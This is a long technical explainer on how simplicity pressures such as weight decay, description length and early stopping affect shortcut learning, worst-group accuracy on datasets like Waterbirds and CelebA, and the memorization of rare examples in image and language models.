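Dividing by β gives K + (N/β) · D, which ranks the rules in the same order. Tripling β therefore has the same effect on the choice as throwing away two thirds of the data.

Take three rules with made-up but convenient numbers:

| Rule | Model bits K | Excess bits per example D |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.25 |
| Robust | 2,100 | 0.05 |
| Environment-specific | 12,100 | 0 |

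Their totals at two dataset sizes are:

| Examples N | β | Shortcut | Robust | Environment-specific | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 5,100 | 3,100 | 12,100 | Robust |
| 20,000 | 3 | 5,300 | 7,300 | 36,300 | Shortcut |
| 300,000 | 1 | 75,100 | 17,100 | 12,100 | Environment-specific |
| 300,000 | 3 | 75,300 | 21,300 | 36,300 | Robust |

The robust rule has the lowest total between 10,000 and 200,000 examples when β is 1, and between 30,000 and 600,000 when β is 3. Raising β from 1 to 3 therefore replaces the robust rule with the shortcut in the smaller dataset and restores the robust rule in the larger one. At 100,000 examples, the robust rule has the lowest total at both values of β.

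A designer needs some idea of which rule the network is using now to decide whether to strengthen the simplicity pressure. More pressure should make the problem worse if the network relies on a crude background feature, but it might help if the network has picked up intricate details of how people collected the data.

Training usually minimizes the average loss plus a penalty with a fixed coefficient c. For a penalty on model bits, β is then c · N / ln 2, so it grows in proportion to the dataset and N/β stays constant. Extra examples therefore can't outweigh the penalty, however many there are, unless the designer lowers c as the dataset grows.

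Pretraining can also move the switching points. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned some of the structure a robust rule needs, so the rule takes fewer additional bits. In the example above, cutting the robust rule from 2,100 bits to 600 would move the first switch from 10,000 examples to 2,500. Pretraining could also shorten the environment-specific rule, which would make the second switch come earlier too.

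### When both rules fit equally well

If two rules have the same D, as in the mazes with only red doors, the data terms cancel and the totals differ by β · (K₂ − K₁). Any positive β therefore selects the simpler rule, and more data of the same kind can't change the choice.

Examples on which the rules disagree do change the choice, and a small number may be enough. Suppose the robust rule fits every example but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The shortcut fails on a small share q of the examples, so its description must also list those exceptions. The list takes about −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q) bits per example in the dataset, by the same calculation that gave 1,370 bits for Waterbirds.

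| Share of exceptions | Excess bits per example | Examples needed for the robust rule to win | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 25,000 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 175,000 | 175 |
| 0% | 0 | no number is enough | none |

The table assumes β = 1, and tripling β triples the last two columns. In each case, a few hundred exceptions to the shortcut are enough to favor the intended rule, but when exceptions are rare, a random sample needs 175,000 examples to include that many. Designers who know the shortcut would do much better to look for exceptions deliberately.

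### Why a small norm can favor a shortcut

Weight decay penalizes the weight norm instead of bits, so we need a separate argument about whether it favors shortcuts. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds the results to get a score. With labels y of 1 and −1, the margin on an example is y times the score, so it is positive when the classifier is right. If some weights classify all the training examples correctly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss slowly approaches the direction of the smallest-norm weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, even without weight decay.

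Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why a max-margin linear classifier would use a shortcut when another feature always gives the right answer. In the simplest case, it wouldn't. Suppose the robust feature equals y, and the shortcut equals y in most examples and −y in the rest. With weights r and s on the two features, the margins are r + s and r − s. Both must be at least 1, so r must be too, and the smallest weights are r = 1 and s = 0. One counterexample of each class is enough to give the shortcut zero weight, however well it predicts the other examples.

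In real data, the robust feature is stronger in some examples than in others. A bird may be clearly visible in one photograph and half hidden in another. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight norm needed to classify handwritten digits grows with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult cases. A model that uses only the robust feature therefore needs a larger norm to fit the majority, where the shortcut works, than to fit the minority, where it fails.

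For a concrete case, let the weakest robust feature in the majority be 0.5·y and the weakest in the minority 3·y. The conditions are then

0.5r + s ≥ 1 and 3r − s ≥ 1

Without the shortcut, r has to be 2 and the squared norm is 4. With it, r = 4/7 and s = 5/7 are enough, and the squared norm falls to 0.84. The shortcut gives the right answer on the majority examples, so the robust feature needs just enough weight to override it on the minority. If the background changes in one of the weak majority examples, the margin for that example becomes 2/7 − 5/7 = −3/7, and the classifier gets it wrong.

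Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. When the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its weight is at least

1 − 2 · √(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖)

where ‖w_min‖ is the norm needed to classify the minority without the shortcut and ‖w_all‖ is the norm needed for everything. If the first is a hundredth of the second, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then takes at least 1.6 off the margin, enough to misclassify any example whose margin was close to 1.

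These results describe the limit of a very weak penalty. A very strong penalty can make the model rely on the shortcut when a weak one would not. Strong L2 regularization keeps the weights so close to zero that every example influences them equally, and each weight ends up proportional to the average of y times its input. In the tidy case, if the shortcut instead had values of 10 and −10 and were right 90% of the time, these averages would be 1 for the robust feature and 8 for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight would be zero under a weak penalty, but here it would be 8 times the robust feature's. Because its values are also 10 times as large, the shortcut would contribute 80 times as much to the score.

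Stopping training early has a similar effect, because the first steps of gradient descent also follow these averages. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the shortcut's influence then fades slowly, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the training time. They checked this on neural networks by duplicating majority images until these outnumbered the minority images ten to one. The networks relied on the shortcut more, even though duplicates don't change which weights have the smallest norm.

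### How memorized noise keeps a shortcut alive

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still fit all its training data by using noise to get right the examples that the shortcut gets wrong, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their inputs consist of a shortcut with values 10 and −10, a robust feature with values 1 and −1, and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. The shortcut is right in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. A linear classifier trained on this data fitted every example, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, when they reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label.

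The norms explain why. Using only the robust feature takes a weight of 1 and a squared norm of 1. Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 0.1, and a squared norm of 0.01, because its values are ten times larger. That leaves k exceptions with a margin of −1. To correct them, the classifier can multiply the random numbers of each exception by its label, add up the results and use 2/d times the sum as weights, where d is the number of random inputs. This raises the margin of every exception by about 2 and barely affects the other examples, because their random numbers are unrelated. The squared norm of these weights is about

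4k / d

With 10 exceptions and 1,000 random inputs, using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions takes a squared norm of about 0.05, compared with 1 for using the robust feature. Puli and colleagues proved that under conditions of this kind, the solution with the smallest weights always depends more on the shortcut than on the robust feature. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are examples.

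This is the linear counterpart of a network that classifies birds by background and memorizes the rest. It also shows how much an L2 penalty depends on the features' units. Each feature is a single number whose sign predicts the label, so the two rules should have descriptions of about the same length. The shortcut rule has the smaller weight norm only because its feature takes larger values.

Puli and colleagues recommend a bias toward equal margins instead. A perfect robust feature can give every example the same margin, whereas a shortcut gives large margins where it is right and small ones where it is wrong. They proved that, in this task, a linear classifier with fewer weights than examples uses only the robust feature if all its margins are equal. One of their penalties adds the squared score to the loss, which discourages large margins. With it, the linear classifier reached 100% accuracy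 when the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. On images and text, their penalties also raised accuracy in the subgroup where ordinary networks did worst. A penalty on the scores may therefore counteract a shortcut that a penalty on the weights encourages.

The margin argument can't explain every shortcut. In the datasets of Shah and colleagues, a classifier that used all the features would have had a larger margin between the examples and its decision boundary, but the networks used only one feature. Whatever makes a network learn the simplest feature early in training seems to be separate from the preference for small weights.

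### What happens when researchers vary the penalty

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change only the L2 coefficient. Shah and colleagues compared a coefficient of 0.01 with one at least ten times smaller, with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature in every case. This shows that weakening the penalty doesn't stop a network from relying on a shortcut. The experiments can't show whether strengthening the penalty increases that reliance, because the networks already relied on the shortcut entirely.

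Puli and colleagues tried a range of coefficients on their linear classifier, this time with 800 inputs. Compared with no penalty, a coefficient of 0.00000001 raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to about 50%. Smaller coefficients had no effect, and larger ones lowered accuracy below the no-penalty level. They suggest that a little regularization limits how much noise the classifier can memorize, while a lot makes it rely on the feature that needs the smallest weight. The calculation with averages also predicts this reliance under strong penalties.

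The opposite can happen when the misleading feature is rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a small pattern, such as a square in the corner, to a few training images from one class. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a tenth. With their strongest pattern, three marked images in a training set of 50,000 or more were enough to make this happen significantly more often. Natural features can have the same effect. When photographs with a certain setting, such as autumn, appeared in training with only one kind of object, ten of them changed the predictions significantly in five of nine trials.

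Weight decay reduced this effect. With a well-chosen amount of it, networks that sorted pictures of clothing responded less to the pattern and classified marked images more accurately, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. Adding random noise to the input images also helped, but clipping large gradients did not help unless it also reduced accuracy. None of these methods removed the correlation completely.

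The difference from the linear classifier makes sense because the features differ in how many examples they help with. A pattern in a handful of images lowers the average loss very little, so even a moderate penalty outweighs the benefit of learning it. A shortcut that works in 90% of the examples lowers the loss a great deal for a small weight, so a stronger penalty makes it more attractive relative to the alternatives. Stronger L2 regularization should therefore suppress features that matter in only a few examples, including misleading ones, and favor common features, such as the background in Waterbirds, when they need little norm.

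Evidence from realistic networks is harder to interpret. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Puli and colleagues compared two combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The combination with the larger values did 20 percentage points better on the subgroup where the network did worst. They attribute this to unstable training that kept the margins from growing, but both settings changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much weight decay contributed.

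### Tasks that need a weaker preference for simplicity

A preference for simple functions can also hurt when there is no shortcut. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for tasks where networks do better with a weaker preference. They changed the preference through the activation function, which turns the weighted sum in each unit into its output. They replaced ReLU, the usual choice, with a curve whose shape a computer could freely set by adjusting about 50 points.

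The search has two loops. The inner loop trains a network from random weights with a fixed activation function. The outer loop adjusts that function to improve accuracy on validation data, then restarts the inner loop with new random weights and a new split of the data. This produces an activation function suited to the task, which later networks can reuse. The complexity measure adds up how much a trained network's output changes along straight lines between training examples.

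On standard image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU, and when it started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth version much like one developers already use. When the same networks had to predict the class number as a quantity, the learned activation functions made them clearly more accurate, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in an input often changes the answer a lot, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap by allowing sharp steps, although the best level of complexity varied, and for some datasets a simple function was best.

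Learned activation functions also helped with addition modulo 27, where networks generalized about ten times sooner and grokking almost disappeared. Networks using a single activation function learned on 22 arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy on those tasks, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from a mismatch between the task and the architecture. However, some networks with learned activation functions lost the rule after longer training, while the ReLU networks that had learned it kept it.

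To study shortcuts, Teney and colleagues used collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in which both parts predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Networks with an activation function learned for the purpose used the photographs more, but they returned to the digits, the simpler feature, if trained long enough. Learning that function also required validation images in which only the photographs predicted the label. A designer who has such images already knows which feature is right and could add them to the training set.

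Simpler models sometimes do better even when conditions change. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They made the models simpler or more complex by smoothing the activation functions or rescaling the normalization layers. They measured each model's simplicity by how sensitive it was to broad patterns in an image compared with fine detail. After fine-tuning, simpler models did better on images from changed conditions, while more complex ones held up better against alterations designed to fool them.

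These changes are not weight decay, and their link to accuracy is only a correlation. But the finding fits the idea that simplicity helps when the unreliable feature is the more intricate one. Simplicity may not help with a photograph of a bird in front of a lake, because the unreliable feature there is the lake, which is the broad pattern.

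## Does strong L2 regularization help the groups a model serves worst?

Most experiments on shortcuts and penalties so far used artificial data. Waterbirds and CelebA allow a more realistic test, because researchers know for every image whether the shortcut works on it. They sort the images into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut feature. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender. About a quarter of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can do well by rarely calling a man blond.

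| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Non-blond women | 71,629 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Non-blond men | 66,874 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Blond women | 22,880 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Blond men | 1,387 |

Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low, because the smallest group makes up only about 1% of the training images in both datasets.

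### Three ways to count mistakes

Write L_g for the average loss in group g, p_g for the group's share of the training data and m for the number of groups. Ordinary training minimizes the first of these quantities, and two common alternatives minimize the others:

- Average loss: Σ p_g · L_g
- Reweighted loss: (1/m) · Σ L_g
- Worst-group loss: the largest L_g

Reweighting makes every group count equally, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, trains on the worst group's loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses and multiplies each group's gradient by its weight.

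The choice matters most when a network can't fit everything. Suppose that the best animal rule it can learn without memorizing any images is wrong on 10% of each Waterbirds group. The training errors are then:

| Solution | Average error | Reweighted error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Animal rule | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Either rule plus memorized exceptions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

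The background rule scores better than the animal rule under ordinary training but worse under the other two objectives. However, a network that can memorize the exceptions gets a perfect score with either rule. Strong regularization could therefore help by penalizing memorization enough to prevent it, provided that the animal rule then scores better on the training loss.

### Group DRO with weak and strong penalties

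In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. They compared the usual L2 coefficient with one 10,000 times larger for Waterbirds and 1,000 times larger for CelebA.

| Dataset | L2 coefficient | Objective | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | Average loss | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
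| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | Group DRO | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | Average loss | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | Group DRO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | Average loss | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | Group DRO | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | 0.1 | Average loss | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| CelebA | 0.1 | Group DRO | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |

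With the weak penalty, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The network fitted nearly every training image, so even the worst group had almost no training loss to reduce. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 percentage points, although Sagawa and colleagues describe its results as similar to those of ordinary training.

With the strong penalty, the networks could no longer fit all the training examples. Ordinary training fit the smallest group poorly, since that group contributes little to the average loss, and the group's accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%. Group DRO kept training accuracy high in every group, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. The stronger L2 regularization therefore hurt the worst group under ordinary training but helped it under group DRO.

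Small weights may not be essential for this. When Sagawa and colleagues used the weak penalty but stopped training after one pass over the data, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 6.7% and 25.0% for ordinary training. They also lowered the learning rate when they used the strong penalty, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, so slower training may account for part of the effect. On a language task where negation words were the shortcut, stronger L2 regularization didn't help the BERT model at any of the seven strengths tested, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

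Even a strong penalty left more overfitting in some groups than in others. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is an adjustable constant. This term is larger for smaller groups, so group DRO gives them more weight during training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

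### Why reweighting fails in large models

If memorization defeats reweighting, reweighting should work better in models too small to memorize. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer network with a reweighted loss and increased its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the widest ones fell below 40% even though they fitted every training image. Average accuracy improved with width. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

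For Waterbirds, they trained a single layer of weights on random combinations of features from a fixed network. This setup has no normalization after the trained weights, so it tests the penalty more cleanly than ResNet-50 does. With 10,000 random features, they varied the L2 coefficient from 10⁻⁹ to 100. Reweighted models were most accurate on the worst group when the penalty was strong enough to cause training errors, but average accuracy was highest with almost no penalty. Models trained on average loss did poorly on the worst group at every penalty strength. L2 regularization had little effect on small models, presumably because they could not memorize much anyway.

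A strong L2 penalty does not always cancel the effect of network size. Among the reweighted networks trained on CelebA with an L2 coefficient of 0.1, the best was still too small to fit all its training data.

The margin argument for linear classifiers explains why the group weights stop affecting the solution. If a classifier can fit every example, a very weak L2 penalty leads to the same smallest-norm solution with or without reweighting, because an example's weight changes how much its loss counts but not the margin required for it. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when reweighting still has an effect.

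The number of examples each rule leaves to memorize then largely determines which rule has the smallest norm. In the 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples with a clean shortcut feature that was wrong for 300 of them. The intended feature was noisy, and its sign was wrong for about 16% of the examples, or roughly 480, so relying on the shortcut left fewer examples to memorize.

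This count depends only on signs, not on how large the margins are. When the groups were the same size, the shortcut was wrong for 1,500 examples, and larger models did better, not worse, on the worst group.

Reweighting doesn't change these counts, because a model has to memorize an image only once, whatever its weight, but discarding images from the larger groups does. Keeping 56 Waterbirds images from each group leaves 224, and the background rule fails on half of them. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the images reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, well above that of the best reweighted network. Models trained on balanced subsets also did reasonably well at most penalty strengths.

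### Learning a feature and using it

Low worst-group accuracy could mean that a network never learned to recognize the bird, or that it did but relies more on the background. To distinguish these cases, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new last layer, which combines the network's features into a score for each class. They kept all the other layers frozen and used held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after this retraining.

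| Original training | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Reweighted loss, stopped early | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

The features of the networks trained on average loss were almost as useful for identifying the bird or the hair color as those of the networks trained with group DRO. Most of the benefit of group DRO therefore came from how the last layer used the features. Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning, though, because a ResNet-50 that had never trained on it reached 88.2% with a new last layer.

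Izmailov and colleagues then varied weight decay from 0 to 0.01 in ordinary training. On CelebA, the network trained without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best, but it had the highest after the last layer was retrained. Decay had made the last layer rely less on the shortcut without improving the features that layer uses. Some decay seemed to help the network learn better features only on a set of satellite images.

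The difference in penalty strength may explain why L2 regularization helped slightly here but caused a drop to 21.3% on Waterbirds. The largest coefficient here was a hundredth of the one used in that experiment. Puli and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their linear classifier, where a tiny penalty helped and larger ones hurt.

Retraining the last layer is not enough by itself. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports no improvement when the held-out images had the same mix of groups as the training set. It also reports that the retrained layer approaches the largest-margin solution extremely slowly, and that the layer's smallest margin is a poor predictor of accuracy in each group. The theory of smallest-norm solutions may therefore poorly describe networks trained for the usual length of time.

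### Penalties on representations

Since the features seem to be good enough, some researchers penalize them instead of the weights. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, collect the inputs to the last layer in a matrix Φ and minimize

L + λ₁ · (sum of the singular values of Φ) + λ₂ · (sum of the squared entries of Φ)

The first penalty favors representations that use few directions, much as weight decay favors low rank in a deep linear network. With this penalty alone, the network might keep the bird's head and drop the wing if the two usually appear together. The second penalty makes the network more likely to keep both.

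| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, weight decay on the last layer | 78.9% | 44.8% |
| Average loss, penalty on representations | 79.8% | 52.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Group DRO, penalty on representations | 88.8% | 91.4% |

The penalty on representations clearly beat weight decay on CelebA, but by less than one point on Waterbirds. On CelebA, changing the loss mattered far more than adding this penalty. Group DRO without the penalty scored over 30 points higher than ordinary training with it. Wen and colleagues took the plain group DRO results from earlier papers, so small differences from those results are less reliable.

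Results on other datasets are less encouraging. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the same penalty on MetaShift, another image dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1% with the penalty and 82.6% with ordinary training. A general preference for compact representations can evidently remove useful features too.

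Park and colleagues use group labels to decide what to penalize. They average the representations in each group and compare, for example, waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water. The difference shows the direction in which the background moves the representation, and they penalize the last layer for using it. A second term rewards the layer for using the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background. Combined with a worst-group loss, the method reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 86.7% on MetaShift. Most of the benefit may come from the loss, since removing both penalty terms on a version of Colored MNIST lowered worst-group accuracy only from 72.8% to 70.7%.

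### Making the shortcut costly

Strong L2 regularization helps the worst group when the loss already penalizes the shortcut but the network can avoid that penalty by memorizing training examples. The penalty can come from using group labels, or from marking the parts of an image that the network should ignore and penalizing it for relying on them. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) found that weight decay was among the most important settings for methods that use marked images on a complex image dataset. But when no images were marked, the accuracy of one method collapsed, and changing the weight decay made no difference.

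There is still little evidence from current language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians. They used a form of group DRO that gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult. Stronger regularization lowered the validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed its range from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. But the groups are kinds of message, so this doesn't show that the model relied less on a shortcut. Standard group DRO made the three smaller Llama models worse.

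The group labels do not have to be exact. In a 2019 experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO with strong L2 regularization still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But in their main comparison they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so designers also need some examples with group labels to find the right penalty strength.

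Group DRO cannot give weight to a group that has no examples. When Park and colleagues removed one combination of label and color from their Colored MNIST training data, worst-group accuracy was 44.1% with group DRO and 59.6% with their penalty. Another group, which made up a tenth of the data, still contradicted the color rule. If no example contradicts a proxy, as in the mazes with only red doors, reweighting cannot penalize a model for relying on it.

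## What does simplicity pressure cost on rare cases?

Even when the training data includes rare cases, a simplicity penalty can remove what a network learned from them. On Waterbirds, researchers could measure this damage because they had labeled the rare groups. Most datasets contain many small groups that nobody has labeled, each of which barely affects average accuracy.

### When memorizing is the best strategy

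Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on such data, a learner has to memorize to be as accurate as possible. Feldman modeled the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. All members of a subpopulation share a label, but a learner can't work out the label until it has seen a member, and it doesn't know how common each subpopulation is.

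One of Feldman's cases, with convenient numbers filled in, has two possible labels and 1,000 training examples. Half of the data comes from 500 uncommon subpopulations and the other half from 500,000 very rare ones.

| Subpopulations | Share of the data, each | Expected number seen exactly once | Accuracy lost by guessing on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 uncommon | 0.1% | 184 | 9.2 points |
| 500,000 very rare | 0.0001% | 500 | 0.025 points |

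The best learner memorizes every label it sees and guesses elsewhere, which gives an error of about 34%. A learner that doesn't memorize singletons, the examples whose subpopulation appears only once in the training data, has an error of about 43%. Memorizing singletons from very rare subpopulations is almost useless, but the learner can't tell which of the 684 singletons those are, so it has to memorize them all.

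Feldman proved that for any learner

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons it gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the average share of the data that belongs to a subpopulation seen once. It is about 0.00027 in this example. Feldman also considered 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons. With two labels, guessing on them adds 4 percentage points to a lowest possible error of 8.5%.

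Ignoring singletons adds almost no error if no subpopulation has a frequency close to one in n, where n is the number of examples, because almost all singletons are then too rare to matter. Wrong labels also reduce the added error. If a singleton's label is right with a probability of only 0.9, ignoring it adds 0.8 times as much error as it would if the label were certain to be right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far such proofs extend to typical datasets.

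Description length does not capture the benefit of memorizing singletons. Storing a singleton's label in the weights takes at least as many bits as listing it with the other labels, so memorizing it doesn't shorten the total description. Memorizing it helps on future examples from the same subpopulation, which the code doesn't transmit. Standard bounds on the generalization gap have a similar problem. Feldman showed that a designer who used them to choose how many labels to memorize would memorize no singletons.

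### Which training examples do networks memorize?

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image networks. They defined a training image's memorization score as the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus that probability after training without it. They defined a training image's influence on a test image as the change in the probability of classifying the test image correctly when the training image is included in training.

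Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs. They instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each on a random 70% of the training images. Every image was therefore missing from about 30% of the runs, so the same runs could provide estimates for all images.

About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual pictures and mislabeled or ambiguous ones, as the theory predicts.

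Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized training images with an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. On CIFAR-100, 888 of the 10,000 test images had at least one such training image, and 774 had only one. Removing these images from the training data lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall decline.

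CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, which explain part of this result. The pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But over 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. Removing an image is also a harsher test than training on it with a penalty, since a regularized network may still learn something from the image.

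### Uneven losses in compressed and regularized networks

Pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero, so it shortens the network's description much as the L0 penalty does. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning and also tested networks with weights rounded to 8 bits. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, and the test images for which the networks' most common prediction changed.

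| Network | Average accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Test images affected, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 classes would pass by chance and the result for 30% pruning means little. Heavier pruning clearly had uneven effects. Some classes did better relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. They conclude that rounding affects classes less unevenly than pruning does. That is true when the comparison is with heavy pruning, but the networks with 30% of their weights removed had the same average accuracy as the rounded ones and fewer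 affected classes.

They also asked 85 people to describe a sample of the images. The dataset's label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. Classifying the image required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, for 44% of the affected images and only 9% of the others. Pruning therefore changed predictions both for badly labeled images and for difficult but legitimate ones.

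In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found that increasing weight decay made a standard ImageNet network more accurate on some classes and less accurate on others. For 17% of the classes in one architecture, 30% in another and 79% in a third, they could reject, at 95% confidence, the hypothesis that weight decay improved accuracy. The last figure suggests that weight decay suited that network badly overall, rather than harming only a few classes.

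This is only indirect evidence about rare cases. Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of images, so the classes that lost accuracy were not rare as a whole. The networks also have normalization layers, so weight decay may have acted through the effective learning rate. Still, a designer who tunes weight decay for average accuracy may lower accuracy on some classes without noticing.

### Facts in language models

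A language model can learn a rule for addition, but it has to memorize facts such as the capital of France. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can memorize by training them on random strings, which no rule can compress. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so training makes little use of the extra precision.

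At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, but developers have trained one such model on around 7 terabytes of text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized until they reached capacity, then stored fewer specifics and more general patterns as the dataset grew. Models would therefore lose most details even without a simplicity penalty.

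Weight decay affects which details a model loses. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) trained versions of a 270-million-parameter model on film reviews with different amounts of decay. Stronger decay significantly raised the loss on rare tokens and barely changed it on common ones. The average loss mostly reflects common tokens, so it hid much of this increase.

An L2 penalty suppresses features that help with only a few examples, and a short calculation shows how strongly. Suppose the network uses one weight w for only a share q of the examples, and the best value without a penalty is w*. Near that value, the average loss rises by about ½·q·h·(w − w*)², where the curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises on the examples that need the weight. Adding the penalty ½λ′w² moves the minimum to

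w = w* · q·h / (q·h + λ′)

With h = 1 and λ′ = 0.001, the weight keeps 99% of its size if 10% of the examples depend on it, half if 0.1% do, and 9% if 0.01% do. The shrinkage is the same whether the weight stores a fact or a mislabeled example.

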